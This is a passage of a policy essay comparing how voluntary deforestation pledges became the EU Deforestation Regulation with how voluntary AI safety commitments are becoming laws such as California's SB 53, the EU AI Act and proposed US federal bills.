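Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently than the others and says it hoped from the start that its framework would inform laws such as SB 53. It also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its competitors, since it blames their behaviour for its decision to drop the pause. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for strong regulation.

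Anthropic's policy proposals are disputed. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and asked Congress for rules. A federal law could bind every American developer, including those that states struggle to reach, but it could also replace stricter state laws.

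### A postponement in Brussels

The EU has delayed a different part of the AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems. The amendment that postponed them, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many of the duties were due to apply six days later. The two delays to the Deforestation Regulation came about as close to the deadline.

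| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Businesses had also complained about the cost of complying with the Act, which made it another target of the EU's drive to cut paperwork.

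The postponed duties concern how companies and public bodies use AI in particular settings, while the promises made in Washington and Seoul mostly concern the development of the most powerful models. The duties for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year. So the EU was willing to retreat on AI regulation, but it didn't return frontier safety to voluntary commitments.

### Washington against the states

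In the United States, the main threat to the state laws has come from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws. Congress can override them, though, and some members have tried.

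On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

That would be twice as often as in Illinois. But a three-year freeze starting in 2026 could have run past the date of the first Illinois audits, and might have left developers with little state oversight while the federal system was being built. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group also objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

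### A new pledge in Paris

Companies are still making voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) initially listed six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, listed nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

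Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents and complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

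Some of this repeats what the law already requires. A developer covered by the EU's AI Act has to report serious incidents whether or not it signed in Paris, and a promise to obey official standards adds little where they are binding. The shutdown commitment is more useful because it explicitly covers models the public never sees. But the declaration only commits developers to being able to shut a model down, and it doesn't repeat the Seoul promise to stop if risks go above a set limit.

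Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Google and Meta, which had both made the White House and Seoul commitments, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. Of the 16 companies that made the original Seoul commitments, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the declaration.

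## What the deforestation path suggests for AI, and where the comparison fails

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how deforestation pledges led to the Regulation and how AI safety promises are turning into law. Any lesson for AI is therefore an untested inference from the two histories. Researchers have, however, compared AI with other voluntary schemes, including one for forests.

### Earlier comparisons

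In January 2020, more than three years before the White House commitments, Arizona State University held a workshop on governing AI through "soft law", meaning standards that companies are free to ignore. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, drew on that discussion in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* to examine three voluntary schemes: forest certification, the ISO 14001 standard for managing a company's environmental impact, and the LEED standard for green buildings. In all three, participation was "quite modest" and the environmental effects seemed small. Coglianese thinks such schemes can still be better than nothing when a legislature is deadlocked, and he warns that his three cases aren't a representative sample.

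A later collection, *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards*, contains several dozen case studies of standards in other industries, intended to inform possible AI standards. One of them, von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, describes a safety programme that chemical companies must follow to belong to their trade association. Von Knebel found mixed evidence that the programme improved safety.

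In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more favourable to voluntary schemes. They looked at aviation and nuclear power, where they think industry groups were key to improving safety.

These studies may disagree because they examined industries in which carelessness harms different people. A plane crash can scare passengers away from every airline, so airlines have a reason to police one another. A farmer who clears forest harms people far away and can still sell the crop. AI carries both kinds of risk. A chatbot that gives bad answers loses customers, but if a thief used a stolen model to help build a weapon, most of the victims would not be customers. Self-regulation should therefore work better against bad answers than against model theft.

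### Promises as drafts of laws

Companies can try out a rule before lawmakers write one. Brazil's soy and cattle buyers used cut-off dates and farm maps for more than ten years before the EU required them, although the Regulation took most of its legal mechanisms from the older timber rules.

AI fits this pattern better than forests do. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, 16 companies promised in 2024 to write their own, and California now requires one from every large frontier developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had argued that self-regulation could help build the infrastructure for formal rules but would probably not be enough alone.

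The chemical industry followed the same path. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its American trade association told members to assess how vulnerable their plants were to attack. A later federal programme adopted these assessments, including their name, and sorted plants by risk as the association had. But it relied on government inspectors, whereas the industry code had let companies use insurance auditors, firefighters and others.

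An industry scheme can be a useful model for a law even if the scheme didn't achieve much. Von Knebel cites a study in which members of the chemical programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. In another, members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants.

Promises can also gain legal force without a new law. Courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so a widely adopted safety practice can become the standard for deciding whether a company was negligent, as Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

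The main problem with this lesson is that AI laws have copied commitments that set no common standard. The Soy Moratorium's cut-off date was the same for every trader, but each AI developer decides in its own framework how much risk is acceptable. A deforestation law written this way would let every importer choose its own cut-off date. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that developers also revise their commitments unilaterally. SB 53 still lets them do so if they publish an explanation.

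Von Knebel is more hopeful that weak early standards can improve. Members of the chemical programme originally rated their own progress on a six-point scale, and the association later made outside audits compulsory. But that change took about fifteen years, and by the early 2000s the association hadn't expelled any company for breaking the rules.

Campaigners who want a promise to become a strong law should therefore care how specific the promise is. Lawmakers can copy much more from a promise to run a named test, or to let a named outside body inspect every new model before release, than from a promise to publish a framework.

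### Companies that want their rivals regulated

Nestlé and Ferrero had already paid for farm maps when they defended the Regulation, which would make their rivals pay for maps too. By the same logic, an AI developer that has spent heavily on safety should want a law that makes its rivals do the same. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the leading developers have invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required, so some of them should have this motive.

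Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but this is a weak test of the theory because the law required little new from the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the stricter SB 1047 despite signing the White House voluntary commitments, much as the soy traders kept to the Moratorium while their associations opposed plot-level tracing.

Companies can also want regulation because it reassures customers. American aviation leaders championed a 1926 law that made some safety certification compulsory, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They believed aeroplanes wouldn't reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. An AI developer trying to sell to hospitals or banks might reason the same way.

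AI developers are likely to support regulation less than chocolate makers do. Farm maps have few uses besides proving where cocoa came from, so their owner loses money if the law fails, but an AI developer can move its safety testers to other work. Delay may also be a bigger burden for the developer than any expense, since a company that pauses to test a model can lose its lead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer weakens its standards, others face market pressure to follow, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

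That pressure could make a developer want a law more, but only if the law binds every serious competitor. One EU regulation mostly does this for a chocolate maker, because its European rivals all sell in the same market. A California law does much less for an American AI developer worried about a Chinese rival.

Campaigners can probably judge whether a company will support regulation better from its spending than from the pledges it has signed. A developer that already pays for outside testing is the obvious one to ask to publicly support a bill that would make testing compulsory.

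### A deadline that companies can miss

The 2020 deforestation deadline was useful to lawmakers because anyone could see that companies had missed it. The White House promises had no deadline, and their scope changed. Wang and colleagues point out that in July 2023 the promises covered models more powerful than the industry's best. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company far behind the leaders could release several new models that the first version didn't cover, but the second would cover each one that improved on the company's previous best.

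Wang and colleagues recommend promises that state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want different promises for different kinds of company, and suggest that signatories publish a report after six months.

The promise to make AI-generated images identifiable shows what can go wrong when such details are left out. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that without enforceable standards or independent oversight, companies can comply symbolically. They could mark their images and say they had kept the promise, even if the marks had little practical use.

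Months after the Seoul promise's deadline, eight of its 20 eventual signatories had not published a framework. California made frameworks compulsory later that year, but there is no good evidence that it did so because of the missed deadline. Even for forests, the missed deadline was not the main reason the EU law came when it did.

If missed deadlines like those in the 2020 pledges become arguments for regulation, a cautious legal department will advise its company against setting any. Ambiguous test results, one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, also make precise safety promises difficult. The EU can define a forest by its area, tree height and canopy cover, but nobody has an equally clear definition of a safe AI model. Developers can more easily make precise promises about what they will do, such as publishing a report by March, than about how safe their models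 will be.

Promises with deadlines also carry a risk for campaigners, because a promise that looks credible may reduce demand for a law until the promise fails. The Consumer Goods Forum gave itself ten years to meet its deforestation pledge. For AI promises, a deadline of six months or a year would make more sense.

### Rules at the border

The Regulation affects farmers outside the EU's authority because importers need the coordinates of their farms. The EU's AI Act also applies to developers abroad if they offer models in the EU. The Deforestation Regulation's weakness is trade diversion, in which goods grown on cleared land are sold to other markets instead. SEI's *Ensuring due diligence policies tackle deforestation* argues that the EU needs additional measures to ensure that cleaner imports lead to less deforestation.

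AI developers can't divert their products quite as soy traders can, because each tonne of soy goes to one buyer, while a developer can sell access to the same model all over the world. If European law requires the developer to test that model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft, customers in Brazil and Japan benefit too. Other duties, such as labelling images or refusing certain requests, are easier to limit to Europe.

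A rule triggered by a sale in Europe would not apply if a developer cancelled its European release or kept its most powerful model for its own staff. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people in Europe can download them from servers abroad, and there may be no importer to hold responsible.

Governments could instead control something that developers need to buy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making exports of AI chips conditional on safety constraints built into the hardware, starting with subsidised trials in places such as national health systems. It treats adoption as a bigger obstacle than the technology. In May 2025, the United States withdrew a rule that linked access to chips with compliance checks. Countries that disliked the conditions would also have a reason to buy or make other chips, another form of diversion.

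Large customers can set conditions for suppliers without a law. Two rival organisations started the first American eco-labels in 1989. The labels barely influenced shoppers, though many had told pollsters that they would pay more for green products. *Green Seal and SCS* (Stewart, 2023) found that one of the labels, Green Seal, grew quickly only in the late 2000s, after institutions adopted green purchasing policies. Stewart doesn't discuss AI, but a health service that bought only from developers with independent audits could similarly encourage more developers to get audited.

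Such conditions work only if customers are prepared to stop buying. As more than 20 companies left the Soy Moratorium in early 2026, Sainsbury's and E.Leclerc expressed support for it but had not suspended purchases from Cargill or Bunge, according to Hurowitz's *CEO Note*. Hurowitz runs Mighty Earth, which campaigns against both traders.

### Getting ready before the start date

Importers first got a working information system 26 days before they were supposed to start using it, which gave opponents of the Regulation a respectable reason to ask for more time. Missing technical standards later gave opponents of the EU's high-risk AI duties a similar reason, and could do so again for opponents of the Illinois audits due in 2028.

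SB 53 avoided this problem by imposing only simple duties, which are easier to start on time but achieve less. Developers could publish a framework without waiting for a new computer system or an agreed way of measuring risk. The law took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it.

Preparation may not be enough if the real objection is to the law itself. Ministers from 18 member states asked to postpone the Regulation weeks before the Commission raised the problem with its computer system. If lawmakers wait for complete technical standards before regulating AI, the models may have changed by the time the standards are ready. Von Knebel reports that the chemical industry let its programme "go stale" in the late 1990s, and quotes advice to re-evaluate such programmes every five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI.

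An AI law could start its duties on time but delay the penalties, as business supporters of the Regulation suggested in November 2025. Or it could begin with incident reports and add audits once auditors know how to do them. Either way, campaigners need money and staff for the years after the vote, because businesses may keep lobbying, as they did over the Regulation.

### Twenty years against two and a half

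President Biden announced the first AI commitments on 21 July 2023 (Griffin, 2023, *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*). Lawmakers took about two and a half years from that date to make part of a promise binding, compared with more than twenty years for forests. But this comparison depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium, July 2006 | Deforestation Regulation applies, December 2026 | 20 years 5 months |
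| New York Declaration on Forests, September 2014 | Deforestation Regulation applies, December 2026 | 12 years 3 months |
| Commission proposes the Deforestation Regulation, November 2021 | It applies, December 2026 | 5 years 1 month |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 1 year 7 months |
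| Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | It can fine developers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

Counting from the Commission's proposals, the EU has taken about five years on both deforestation and AI. AI lawmaking looks eight times as fast if the count starts from the first promise instead. But the Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the White House promises, so they can't have prompted it.

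SB 53 also requires much less than the Regulation. A forest law modelled on SB 53 would make soy traders publish a deforestation policy, follow it and report serious incidents. They could keep buying soy from newly cleared land if their policy allowed it. The EU might well have managed to pass such a law years earlier.

An AI law modelled on the Regulation would set one limit on how dangerous a model may be and keep every model above it off the market. More than three years after the White House promises, neither California nor the EU has set such a limit. The short gap between those promises and SB 53 is good evidence that a legislature can act quickly when the largest companies already do most of what the law requires, but it is weak evidence of how long a ban would take.

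A law passed quickly may not last either. Congress could still override SB 53. Wang and colleagues note that the government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but didn't undo the White House promises.

### Satellites can't see a training run

Mighty Earth can monitor a palm oil plantation by satellite without its owner's cooperation, but outsiders can't observe an AI developer training a model that way. A company can also use a model internally for months before outsiders learn that it exists. Campaigners who press a developer to keep its promises therefore often have to rely on what the developer publishes.

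*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Three of the methods it considers for checking on developers can't work under self-regulation without an independent certifier, because each needs a trusted third party for its result to mean anything. Self-regulation has an advantage only in keeping a model's written reasoning clear enough to monitor.

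This difference favours legislation over promises, but only if the law gives inspectors access. A law based on companies' own reports would leave outsiders knowing little more than before. Where legislation isn't possible yet, the most useful promise a company can make is to give independent testers access.

The contrast with forests is less sharp than it first appears. Satellites can show that someone cleared a plot, but not whether the beans in a container came from there. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, whereas an importer can't learn about a farmer's tax records by testing a sack of cocoa.

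### A few developers, millions of farms

Five to six million smallholders grow most of the world's cocoa, while only 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments by late 2025. Campaigners can win promises more easily when they have fewer companies to persuade. BBB National Programs' *Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) describes research finding that self-regulation works best among a small number of similar companies with shared problems, especially alongside a credible threat of regulation. The publisher promotes self-regulation, yet it accepts the need for such a threat. Von Knebel suggests concentrating on the few most influential AI developers instead of trying to win over a whole industry.

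Regulators would benefit even more from there being so few AI developers. The Commission expects member states to spend €18 million a year on enforcing the Regulation, and the same amount would pay for €900,000 of inspection a year at each of 20 AI developers. These companies could also afford the burden of regulation, whereas the Deforestation Regulation places significant burdens on developing economies, according to the World Bank's *Due Diligence in Supply Chains*.

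But a few rich companies can resist more effectively than scattered farmers. *Efficacy of AI Activism* includes the objection that earlier protest movements never faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Lobbying on that scale makes a strong law harder to pass, which is a reason to seek company promises as well.

Promises from most AI developers may not be enough. The Soy Moratorium worked with about 90% of the market because each farmer who found another buyer cleared only a little forest. If nine out of ten AI developers are careful, the tenth could still cause most of the harm. A law is more likely to bind that developer, since those least interested in safety are also the least likely to sign a pledge. The AI Act, for example, binds Meta even though it did not sign the code of practice.

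### Governments that see AI as a race

Brazil and Indonesia objected to the Regulation as an attack on their sovereignty and their exports. With AI, governments also fear losing a strategic technology to a rival. Sam Altman has cited this risk to argue against requiring approval before release, and Anthropic has used a version of the same argument against pausing unilaterally.

Rivalry makes national laws harder to pass and treaties even harder to agree. Company promises can sometimes spread between countries more easily. In December 2024 a Chinese think tank announced safety commitments by Chinese companies that strongly resembled the Seoul ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks the companies were not necessarily uninterested when they didn't join at first.

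Rivalry is a reason to start international work with promises, which could give American and Chinese companies a shared vocabulary for a later agreement. Promises are unlikely to achieve much more, because similar wording doesn't help an American developer find out what a Chinese competitor is doing.

### Harm that may not wait

Forest loss is gradual, so a late law can still protect the remaining forest, whereas a serious AI accident could do much of its damage at once.

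In other industries, regulation often followed disasters. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the United States began requiring approval before a medicine could be sold only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and regulators tightened aviation standards after accidents such as the 1956 Grand Canyon crash. AI regulation could follow the same course, but the first AI disaster might be far larger.

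Restricting a technology may not require a disaster. *Go Mobilize* argues that protests against genetically modified crops helped bring about an unofficial European moratorium in the late 1990s, even though there had been no clear warning incident. Its confidence that those protests are a relevant comparison for AI is only 50 to 60%.

The possibility of sudden harm is an argument for seeking company promises in the short term, because a developer can change its practice next week. *Corporate campaigns work* cites animal welfare groups that won rapid reforms from companies through negotiation and public pressure, and says AI campaigners should be able to learn from them. But the possibility of sudden harm is an even stronger argument against repeating the sequence seen with deforestation, in which companies spent ten years missing a target before the EU proposed a law. Campaigners can ask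 a developer to admit outside testers this month while supporting a bill that would require it to, as long as they don't let the developer's agreement become a reason to drop the bill.
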